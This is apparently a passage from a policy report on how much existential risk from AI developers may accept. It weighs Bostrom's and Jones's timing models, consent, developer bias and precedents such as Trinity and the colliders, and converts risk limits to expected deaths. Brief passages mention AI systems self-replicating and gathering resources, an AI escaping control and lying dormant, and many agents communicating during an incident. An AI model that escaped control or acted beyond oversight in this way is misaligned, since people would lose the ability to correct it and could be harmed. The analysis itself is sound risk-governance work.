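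Bostrom then considers delaying launch while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best delay at about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%. Under his formula, both delays end when the risk is about 19%. Another year of waiting would then cut the risk by about two percentage points, too little to make up for the deaths during that year.

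That 19% seems too high even by Bostrom's own standard. He assumes a constant yearly death rate of 1 in 40, which gives the right life expectancy but the wrong number of deaths now. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population, while his assumption implies more than three times as many. With the true rate in the same formula, launch comes at a risk of about 6%. (The rate would climb as the present population aged, so this holds only for fairly short delays.)

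Bostrom's more elaborate models account for impatience, better quality of life and aversion to gambling with one's lifespan. In most of them, the best choice is a modest delay late in development, once a system capable of general intelligence exists and researchers can study it. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he left the interests of future generations for later work. His main claim, that fairly early superintelligence would raise life expectancy, is "clear" in the PDF but "plausible" in the forum version.

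A developer who wants to weigh risks against benefits therefore first has to settle old disputes about whether future people count and how much a longer life is worth. Depending on the answers, the same 10% risk of extinction may be well worth taking or morally unacceptable. Defenders of a fixed limit think there are good reasons not to let a developer make that choice alone, and the example of the heart patient illustrates them.

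### Nobody learns from ruin

Surgeons know roughly how dangerous a bypass is from the results of past operations, but there is no such record for human extinction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, whose lead author is Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that weighing AI's benefits against extinction also differs from weighing a drug's benefits against its side effects, because the side effects are local and extinction is global and permanent.

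Expected value works best where people can correct their estimates. An insurer who misprices a thousand policies finds out and changes the price. Bostrom's point about trial and error applies here, because if people underestimated the risk of extinction and then went extinct, nobody would be left to correct the estimate.

Weighing risk against benefit works even less well when the bet is repeated. Imagine a bet that doubles the value of the future with 90% probability and destroys it with 10%. Its expected value is 1.8 times the starting value, so someone who maximizes expected value takes it every time it is offered. After 20 rounds the expected value is over 100,000 times what it was at the start, but there is only a 12% chance that anyone is alive, and all of the expected value comes from those cases. Someone who maximizes expected value can avoid this result by denying that the future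 can keep doubling in value, as Jones in effect does by putting a ceiling on wellbeing. Without a ceiling, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking in his model in exchange for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the greater the possible damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. He supports this with examples from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person would be worse. In both cases, the burden of proof depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Price concludes that people who want to set aside the existential risk from AI carry a much heavier burden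 of proof than people who want to take it seriously. As a crude upper bound on an acceptable risk, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights.

Price's principle is more compatible with expected value than it may sound. In an expected-value calculation, a harm that is a thousand times larger has to be a thousand times less likely for the product to stay the same. The principle is an effective reply to people who dismiss the risk because it is unlikely, but Jones and Bostrom already take the risk seriously. To answer them, a defender of the rule needs the point about correction or one of the next two points.

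### Consent

A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a few companies and governments would make the decision about superintelligence for everyone, including people who have never heard of the choice, and nobody could opt out.

The people exposed to the risk also have different interests. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, while young, comfortable people do better by waiting. Jones finds a similar split between rich and poor. A 75-year-old with cancer and a healthy 20-year-old could agree on every fact about AI and still want launch dates decades apart. Averaging their interests to choose a date wouldn't mean that the 20-year-old had agreed to the risk.

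As it stands, the argument from consent would also rule out risks that most people accept. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, and a society that required everyone's consent to every risk would have no cars, power stations or hospitals. People generally accept these risks because they are small, nearly everyone both imposes them and benefits from them, and victims or their families can claim compensation. Laws that most people had some say in also limit these risks. Existential risk from AI meets few of these conditions at present, and nobody could compensate the victims of extinction.

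People who are dying now, like Bostrom's patient, have not consented to a delay either. If developers need permission to expose the young to danger, they may also need permission to withhold a cure from the old. The usual answer is that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. Most people and most legal systems accept this distinction, but strict utilitarians do not. Without some distinction of this kind, the appeal to consent supports going ahead about as strongly as it supports delay.

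The disagreement over utilitarianism is also about whose values should govern the decision. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. The worry has a basis in utilitarian theory, because Bostrom (2003) puts safety ahead of almost everything else but defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or its potential. If happy machines replaced humanity and filled the galaxies, that would not clearly count as a loss under this definition. Someone could therefore follow Bostrom's maxim to minimize existential risk and still be unconcerned about human extinction. Under this report's definition of existential risk, the avoidance rule would not allow humanity to be replaced in this way.

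In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter complains that Hendrycks assumes impartial utilitarianism is wrong because he dislikes its conclusions. The commenter notes that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. This is a fair criticism of Hendrycks's moral philosophy, but it is much weaker against a claim about consent. Even if a controversial moral theory were true, its supporters would need some authority to risk everyone else's lives on it.

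### Who does the sums

Surgeons who are paid for each operation may sincerely come to believe that more patients need surgery. AI developers have much more at stake, including money, careers and a place in history.

Price gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, had warned that the seals could fail in cold weather, and the night before the launch they argued for hours against going ahead. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but overruled their engineers after NASA officials objected strongly. NASA's own engineers put the risk of catastrophic failure at about 1 in 100. Its managers, who had been under pressure to launch, told the later inquiry that they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, a thousand times lower.

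Well-meaning people can still make such errors. When several of them can each start a project alone, the one who starts it is likely to be the one who most overestimates its value. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten developers each consider a project that is in fact harmful, and each independently has a 10% chance of judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Self-interest adds to the problem. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

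Of the three arguments for a limit, I think this one needs the least philosophy, so it persuades the widest range of people. Someone can believe that expected value is the correct standard and still doubt that an interested party will calculate it correctly. But the argument supports outside review as much as it supports a rule, because much of the objection would disappear if disinterested people did the calculation.

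### Precaution has victims too

People who argue for caution also make mistakes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is probably the best-known critic of the strong form of the precautionary principle, such as the Wingspread Declaration's version, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, he considers the principle "hopelessly vague" because it doesn't specify how much precaution is enough. He also considers it incoherent because, applied consistently, it would forbid both a technology and a ban on that technology. A regulator who blocks a technology to prevent harm also blocks its benefits, and losing those benefits is itself a harm. With AI, they might include faster vaccine development.

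Sunstein suspects that psychology explains some of the precautionary principle's appeal. People tend to dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice the harm a new technology might cause and overlook the good it would do. Some also trust whatever seems natural, even though some natural products, such as tobacco, kill people.

These objections are much stronger against a rule that forbids every kind of harm than against one that forbids risking extinction. The avoidance rule covers only one outcome, so in most choices it cannot forbid both acting and holding back. A ten-year delay to a vaccine would be terrible, but humanity would recover and still get the vaccine. The rule becomes incoherent only when holding back also carries an appreciable existential risk, as it might if AI were the best defense against an engineered pandemic. The objection that the rule is vague is harder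 to answer while nobody has defined "appreciable".

In his legal writing, Sunstein himself has defended a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic harms. Under it, regulators count the full expected harm of the worst case, even when it is improbable, and may pay extra for a margin of safety, much as people buy insurance. When nobody can assign probabilities, regulators may sometimes have reason to eliminate any risk of the worst case. They still have to consider what would be lost by taking the precaution and whether it creates catastrophic risks of its own. Advanced AI has the three features that he thinks make a case hardest: large benefits, a catastrophic worst outcome and no known probability for that outcome.

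### A tenfold margin

A margin of safety seems like a sensible compromise. Developers could still weigh benefits against risks, but would require the benefits to be much larger. Saunders suggested perhaps ten times larger, to allow for errors in the calculation.

Readers of his essay replied that this would cripple responsible developers. One gave the example of an American government project that carries an 8% risk of an AI takeover, while a reckless Chinese project carries 50%. If the American project would displace the Chinese one, it would cut the risk by a factor of about six. That is less than the required factor of ten, so the American project would have to stop and the Chinese one would continue. The same reader doubted that any current AI company could meet the standard, because companies do not protect their algorithmic secrets well enough from theft by dangerous actors. He conceded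 that a policy could cripple developers and still be good.

Saunders then withdrew the figure as a test for actions that carry percentage points of existential risk. He now prefers something like a 95% chance that the action does more good than harm, after allowing for the developer's bias, and he remains suspicious of any case where the benefits only just balance the risks. Another participant cared less about the number than about how many well-informed people without a conflict of interest had examined the decision, and how much they agreed.

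Saunders was right to give up the tenfold margin. The critics' example shows that the margin can be too strict, but it can also be far too loose. In Bostrom's simplest model, success adds 1,360 years to the average life and failure costs 40. Requiring the expected gain to be ten times the expected loss lowers the highest acceptable risk of killing everyone only from 97% to about 77%. In Jones's model, at *γ* = 2 with rapid growth and doubled lifespans, a tenfold margin lowers the cut-off from 29% to about 4%, which is still a 1 in 25 chance of extinction. Such a margin helps only if the estimates are roughly right, and it would not have covered the thousandfold disagreement at NASA.

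### How strong should the rule be?

People could read the avoidance rule as an absolute ban, a strong presumption, or a heavy weight in a comparison of risks and benefits.

An absolute ban has the advantage that nobody can argue their way around it. But it would forbid accepting a 2% risk of extinction to remove a separate 5% risk, and it would forbid every available option if they all carried an appreciable risk. It also doesn't fit Soares's sentence, which contains the words "whenever possible".

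The heavy weight fails for the same reason the tenfold margin did. Under any fixed weight, a developer who expects a large enough benefit can still justify taking the risk. Even with a weight of one hundred, Bostrom's simplest model would allow a 25% risk of killing everyone.

The rule is best read as a strong presumption against any action that carries appreciable existential risk. Greater wealth or better medicine would not be enough to overturn it, as long as a safer way of getting them might exist. To overturn it, the developer would have to show that every alternative, including waiting, leaves humanity with a higher existential risk, and people who do not stand to gain would have to judge the evidence.

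Supporters of this reading should admit that delay could harm people alive today. If superintelligence could prevent most deaths, each year of delay would mean up to 62 million deaths that it could have prevented. A one-percentage-point risk of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, counting only people alive now. A year's delay that lowers the risk by a full point is therefore worth it even for people alive now. If safety research lowers the risk more slowly than that, following the presumption means that people who are old or ill today give up a chance of survival for the sake of everyone who would come later.

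## Have scientists held back from experiments that might end humanity?

Following a presumption against existential risk means giving up something people want because of a disaster that has never happened. Scientists have faced this choice at least five times since 1945, over the first atomic bomb, particle colliders, gene splicing, enhanced viruses and mirror-image bacteria. In most cases they studied the danger and then went ahead.

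### The Trinity test

The first test of an atomic bomb, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico in July 1945. Some of the bomb's designers had feared that its heat might make nuclei in the air or the sea fuse, setting off more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, had considered this "terrible possibility" by 1942. Several physicists studied the danger and decided that it could not happen.

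Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument at Los Alamos in August 1946, a year after the test. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen nuclei would heat the air with how fast electrons would radiate that heat away. The fire could spread only if the heating was faster than the loss. Where their data were poor, they assumed the worst, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was thin at extreme temperatures, where losses were only about 1.6 times gains. But to reach those temperatures, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 100 meters across, which would take the complete fission of over a thousand tonnes of material, compared with the roughly six kilograms of plutonium in the Trinity device.

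They ended less confidently, writing that the fire might conceivably spread in some more complicated way, and that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considers the analysis fairly definitive. He also points out that it doesn't estimate the probability of disaster or provide any way to derive an estimate.

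In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's senior physicists. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in the 1970s that there was never any such probability because ignition was "simply impossible". When Kent asked about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

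Kent doubts that the number came from a real calculation, but he thinks Compton probably did say it, since Compton never corrected Buck. If so, Compton presumably believed that three in a million was about the highest risk anyone should accept. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. He would also be the only person in these five cases who had a numerical limit and claimed to have checked the action against it. It is a little suspicious, though, that the calculated risk fell just under the limit, particularly since nobody can find the calculation.

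Not everyone was satisfied. Teller told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than later bombs would be, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from what they knew. Early in 1946, before a planned underwater test, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman objected that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. His letter reached the general in charge of the bomb project, but it is not clear that it changed anything.

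Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares Trinity with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources without human help, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström finds this eerily similar to the ending of the Los Alamos report. In both cases, the people in charge went ahead.

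Häggström made the comparison in August 2025, when GPT-4 was already old, and the model did nothing of the kind he had in mind. He writes as if the Los Alamos report came before the test, but it was finished thirteen months afterwards. Scientists also end papers by asking for more research so often that the shared wording proves little. The difference between the two cases seems to me more worrying than the likeness. The Los Alamos physicists could calculate from well-understood forces how far they were from disaster, and they put the safety factor at 1.6. No theory of AI allows such a calculation, so OpenAI had to test the model to find out what it could do.

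### Particle colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed the worry that it might create a black hole in a letter to a magazine, but he mentioned another possibility, the strangelet, and newspapers reported it. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains "strange" quarks as well as ordinary ones. A stable one with a negative charge could absorb one nucleus after another until it consumed the Earth. The laboratory's director asked four physicists for a report, including Wilczek, whom *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes as an "inadvertent rabble-rouser".

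Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that a disaster required four unlikely things at once. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make them, and they would have to carry a negative charge. The physicists also cited the Moon, where cosmic rays have caused some 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei over billions of years, at energies comparable to those in an earlier Brookhaven machine. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago. The panel saw no reason to delay RHIC, but it declined to say what probability of disaster would be acceptable.

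According to Kent, the panel derived several upper limits on the chance of disaster over the machine's ten-year life in the first version of its report, and said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew the remark after he objected.

Kent has a guess about how four able physicists came to write it. If RHIC were certain to cause a disaster, then about 10,000 dangerous strangelets should have formed on the Moon, under the panel's most cautious assumptions. The Moon's chance of surviving would have been e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero, so the Moon's existence rules out certain disaster. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC is only 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon is one. The Moon's chance of surviving is then e^(−1), or about 37%, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size.

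These figures are upper limits. The true risk may be zero, and Kent accepts that it is if current theory is right. He wanted to know whether the limits would be good enough by themselves, as some physicists had claimed. The panel's revised calculation put the risk at no more than 1 in 100,000, which with six billion people alive meant up to 60,000 expected deaths. A second group, whose leader also headed CERN's panel, calculated a tighter main limit of 2 in 100 million, or up to 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have approved a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders. The group's leader thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

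Kent worked out a stricter limit from British policy on nuclear waste, which did not accept a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to everyone alive gives

10^(−6) × 5 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^(−15) per year,

and counting future generations lowers it to about 10^(−22). He conceded that the benefits of physics might justify a looser limit, but anyone who argued that way would have to stop calling the risk negligible. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger is no excuse for adding an avoidable one.

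He advised society to agree on acceptable limits beforehand and to bring in experts with no stake in the experiment. Such experts are hard to find in a field this small. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, might have gained from a delay at RHIC, yet its physicists also found no danger. That is mildly reassuring, though they were planning a similar experiment themselves.

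The main fear about CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started in 2008, was that it might create a microscopic black hole that would grow. The legal scholar Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how the reassurances changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might make one under certain assumptions. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. The next year a respected theorist cast doubt on Hawking radiation, and CERN then commissioned a new argument from astronomy.

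In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) argued that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth without destroying it. However, a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly straight through the planet, while one made in the LHC could be slow enough to stay. They therefore also pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes and have survived. They concluded that there was no conceivable danger.

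The physics seems strong to me, and the last argument was better than the ones it replaced, but the review process was weaker. Four of the five reviewers worked in CERN's theory division. One of them, John Ellis, told a magazine in 2010 that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". He meant that the cosmic-ray argument always settles the matter, and he added that people had a right to see CERN demonstrate it. But Kent had used the same phrase in 2003, when he warned against treating risk analysis as a way of justifying a foregone conclusion.

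Both colliders ran, and all the extra care went into papers that didn't change the experiments. Kent thought that more theoretical work, perhaps with some cautious smaller experiments first, could have tightened the limits on RHIC's risk considerably.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They often grew the combined DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some feared that an altered strain might escape and spread a toxin, antibiotic resistance or genes that cause cancer. Nobody seriously expected human extinction, so the risk was catastrophic at most.

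Some of the scientists doing this research warned of its risks. Paul Berg of Stanford had already postponed one of his own experiments after a colleague objected. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories gave no probability of harm and said their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". By all accounts, everyone complied with the request.

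The pause lasted about seven months, until some 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, where the AI principles would later be drafted, in 2017. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recorded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should resume, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They set out four levels of containment. The lowest required lab coats and no eating at the bench, and the highest required airlocks, showers on leaving and filtered or incinerated exhaust air. A few experiments, including cloning toxin genes and DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits because no existing containment was good enough.

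The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into guidelines in 1976. For some experiments, the guidelines also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law. But NIH paid for the great majority of the work and could withhold the money, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains.

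Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, reported that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. He thought the early caution had won the public's trust. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, relays criticisms that almost everyone at the meeting was a molecular biologist, that the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy, and that the scientists may have wanted to prevent outsiders from imposing stricter rules.

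### Enhanced viruses

The controversial kind of gain-of-function research makes a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly to learn how it might evolve. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. If such a virus escaped, it might start a pandemic.

Experts disagreed about the risk by a factor of at least three million. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic, which might kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, calculated that his work would start one less than once in 30 billion years.

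In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in this way. It asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily, and later exempted some projects. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. To approve a project, reviewers had to find, among other things, that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. This requirement is about as close as any official policy has come to the words "whenever possible", although it covered only research that the US health department paid for. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work until officials had written a stricter policy.

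### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. Chemists can make the opposite forms. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from them. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to recognize a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail to recognize it too.

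In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread unchecked through ecosystems. They gave no probability, and thought that building one would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, and that funders refuse to support attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not real. They held this view even for organisms with built-in safeguards, because safeguards can fail or be removed. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell and gave it up.

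Scientists have so far heeded the call. In 2025 they met in Paris and elsewhere to discuss it, and a UNESCO committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The scientists disagreed about how far short of a living mirror cell research should stop. Some wanted to avoid building a mirror ribosome, which would make mirror proteins in quantity, while others considered it too useful for medicine to give up. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists complained that the international community still had no plan for the danger. The restraint therefore depends on scientists and funders continuing to agree.

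### Care or abstention?

| Case | Feared outcome | Who assessed it | Number or argument | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, 1945 | Burning atmosphere | The project's own physicists | Heat losses exceed gains; "three in a million" is disputed | Went ahead |
| RHIC and LHC | Strangelets, black holes | Physicists chosen by the laboratories | Theory, and the survival of the Moon and stars | Went ahead |
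| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Escaped germs, cancer | Molecular biologists | No number | Paused, then resumed under containment; a few experiments deferred |
| Gain-of-function, from 2014 | Pandemic | Government advisers, rival experts | Estimates millions of times apart | Paused, reviewed case by case, halted again |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | Collapse of ecosystems, mass death | Scientists in and near the field | No number; no known natural defence | Given up so far |

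Only the mirror-life scientists gave up an entire research goal. The Asilomar biologists mostly continued their research with containment matched to the risk. But they deferred a few experiments because no available precaution was good enough, which is the same reasoning as the avoidance rule.

At least the first three fears look unfounded today, as someone who doubts that AI is dangerous could point out. But physicists dismissed the fear of a burning atmosphere with a calculation, and biologists learned that gene splicing was safe by doing it under containment, where a mistake would probably have been survivable. AI developers have no such calculation, and as their models become more capable, they may also lose the ability to experiment where mistakes are survivable.

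Having few people involved, a common explanation for successful restraint, helps but isn't enough. It helped with mirror life, which only a few laboratories could have attempted, and with recombinant DNA, where one agency provided most of the funding. But the Trinity test went ahead even though there was only one project. Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test. AI partly meets this condition, because few companies can build the most capable models. But no single funder can cut off money to all of them, and each can cite its competitors as a reason to continue.

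Weak commercial demand probably mattered more. The Asilomar scientists noted in 1975 that gene splicing had no practical application yet. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records that Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors of gene cloning, signed the 1974 letter even though he was not on the committee behind it. He helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and a pause would have been harder to arrange after that. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model could settle disputes in which economic self-interest was strong. Commercial demand for the AI that people fear is strong, because that AI would be a later version of the models companies already sell.

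Substitutes made it easier for scientists to abstain from dangerous experiments. Chemists can make mirror-image drug molecules without a mirror bacterium, so the scientists who gave up the organism kept most of the medical benefit. The weakened bacteria adopted at Asilomar similarly gave researchers a safer alternative. AI has partial substitutes, such as systems that work only on protein structures or weather forecasts, and these could deliver some of the hoped-for medical progress. But they would not replace a general system that can do most office work, and the leading companies are competing to provide that generality.

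In the successful pauses, it was also clear which experiments were covered. The 1974 letter listed two types of experiment, and a biologist could tell whether a planned one was on the list. A self-replicating mirror cell is similarly well defined, even if the steps leading up to it are in dispute. AI has no agreed equivalent. A model's abilities grow gradually, and a company can hand over its research to AI one task at a time without ever clearly crossing a line.

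Mirror life was also at least ten years away when the researchers working toward it stopped. They had some grants and years of work to lose, but no customers or investors waiting for returns. Berg's colleagues stopped within about two years of the first gene-splicing experiments. AI developers who stopped now would interrupt work that already supports large businesses, so these two precedents are weak evidence of whether they would stop voluntarily.

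## How large does a risk have to be to count as appreciable?

A developer who is willing to stop still needs to know which risks are large enough to justify stopping. Regulators in other industries have used numerical risk limits for decades, and a few writers have proposed limits for AI, but some are set per flight and others per year or per century. They can be compared by converting them to expected deaths. About 8 billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths.

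The scale is crude, because it ignores future generations and any permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

### Limits from AI, aviation and nuclear power

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives a limit for AI of 0.001% (1 in 100,000) per century. If every year carries the same risk, that is 1 in 10 million per year, or 800 expected deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. Price's crude upper bound in *Big bang, low bar* is also 1 in 10 million, but it applies to each flight, and AI development has no obvious equivalent of a flight.

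Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collected limits from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Many regulators elsewhere use 1 in a million per year as the limit on an individual's risk of death. Most of them seem to have copied this figure after reviewing what other industries did, so its popularity is weak evidence that it is right.

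These limits protect individuals, and a nuclear plant endangers relatively few people. For accidents that kill many people at once, regulators use much stricter "societal" limits. The acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million per year under British rules for transporting dangerous substances to 1 in 100 billion per year under Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels.

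The loosest limit in the societal range allows a 1 in a million chance per year of 1,000 deaths, or 0.001 expected deaths a year. An extinction risk of about 1 in 8 trillion per year has the same number of expected deaths. By that standard, the limit in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* is 800,000 times too loose. Kent's limit for colliders, about 1 in a quadrillion per year, falls within the range.

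| Limit as published | Unit and period | Same limit as a yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*: under 1 in 100,000 | All of humanity, per century | 1 in 10 million | 800 a year |
| *Big bang, low bar*: about 1 in 10 million | One flight | Depends on what counts as a flight | 800 per "flight" |
| US aviation: 1 in a billion | One flight-hour | About 1 in 114,000, for one AI system running nonstop | 70,000 a year |
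| British nuclear, unacceptable: above 1 in 10,000 | One person, per plant per year | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 a year |
| British nuclear, broadly acceptable: below 1 in a million | One person, per plant per year | 1 in a million | 8,000 a year |
| Societal limits for 1,000 deaths: 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion | One kind of accident, per year | 1 in 8 trillion to 1 in 800 quadrillion | 0.001 to 0.00000001 a year |

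The aviation limit of one in a billion is less strict than it sounds because it applies to a single hour. An AI system that ran all year at that level of risk would have a 1 in 114,000 chance of ending humanity, which is nearly 90 times the yearly limit in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Companies also run many copies at once. About 1,200 agents communicated with each other during OpenAI's July incident. If that many ran all year, and each hour of each agent's work independently carried a one-in-a-billion risk, the chance of extinction would be about 1% a year.

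### Per action, per company or per year?

The rocket industry shows how regulators can divide a risk limit among several hazards. US launch rules used to set a limit of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Koessler and colleagues describe how the industry later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three hazards together. The total barely changed, because three times 30 in a million is almost 1 in 10,000. If the regulators had applied the new figure to each hazard, they would have more than tripled the permitted risk.

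A risk limit for all of humanity must likewise be divided before any company can use it. Suppose the world accepted a risk of 1 in 100,000 per century, or 1 in 10 million per year. If ten companies shared that equally, each could impose a risk of 1 in 100 million per year. If a company took 100 risky actions a year, each action could carry a risk of only 1 in 10 billion. A developer who applied the original 1 in 100,000 to every action would allow 100,000 times too much risk per action.

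Nobody is currently responsible for dividing the total risk allowance among companies. Equal shares would be simple, but each new company would shrink the others' shares, and one careless company could use up the whole allowance.

The period over which risk is measured also matters. A developer could keep within a limit of 1 in 100,000 per century by taking the entire risk in one day and none for the rest of the century. That day's activity would carry 80,000 expected deaths. A yearly limit prevents this, but it can miss harm that takes longer to occur. Koessler and colleagues suggest that counting harm over 12 months might suit the yearly business cycle, but note that a terrorist may need several years to develop a biological weapon. A 12-month count would also miss the harm from an AI system that escapes control and does nothing harmful for two years.

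Other industries can also limit the area they consider. US nuclear rules cover individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles. An assessment of AI risk may have to cover the whole world.

### When the calculation may be wrong

The possibility of a flawed analysis more than tripled the estimated risk in the earlier example of handing over AI research, and it matters far more for an allowance as small as 1 in 10 billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula. If X is the catastrophe, the total risk is

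P(X) = P(X | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(X | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a team calculates a risk of one in a billion, the chance that its argument is flawed is 1 in 1,000, and the risk of catastrophe is 1% if it is flawed. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. If the figures covered a century, the possibility of error alone would use up everything that *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* would allow. Refining the calculation to one in a trillion would make almost no difference.

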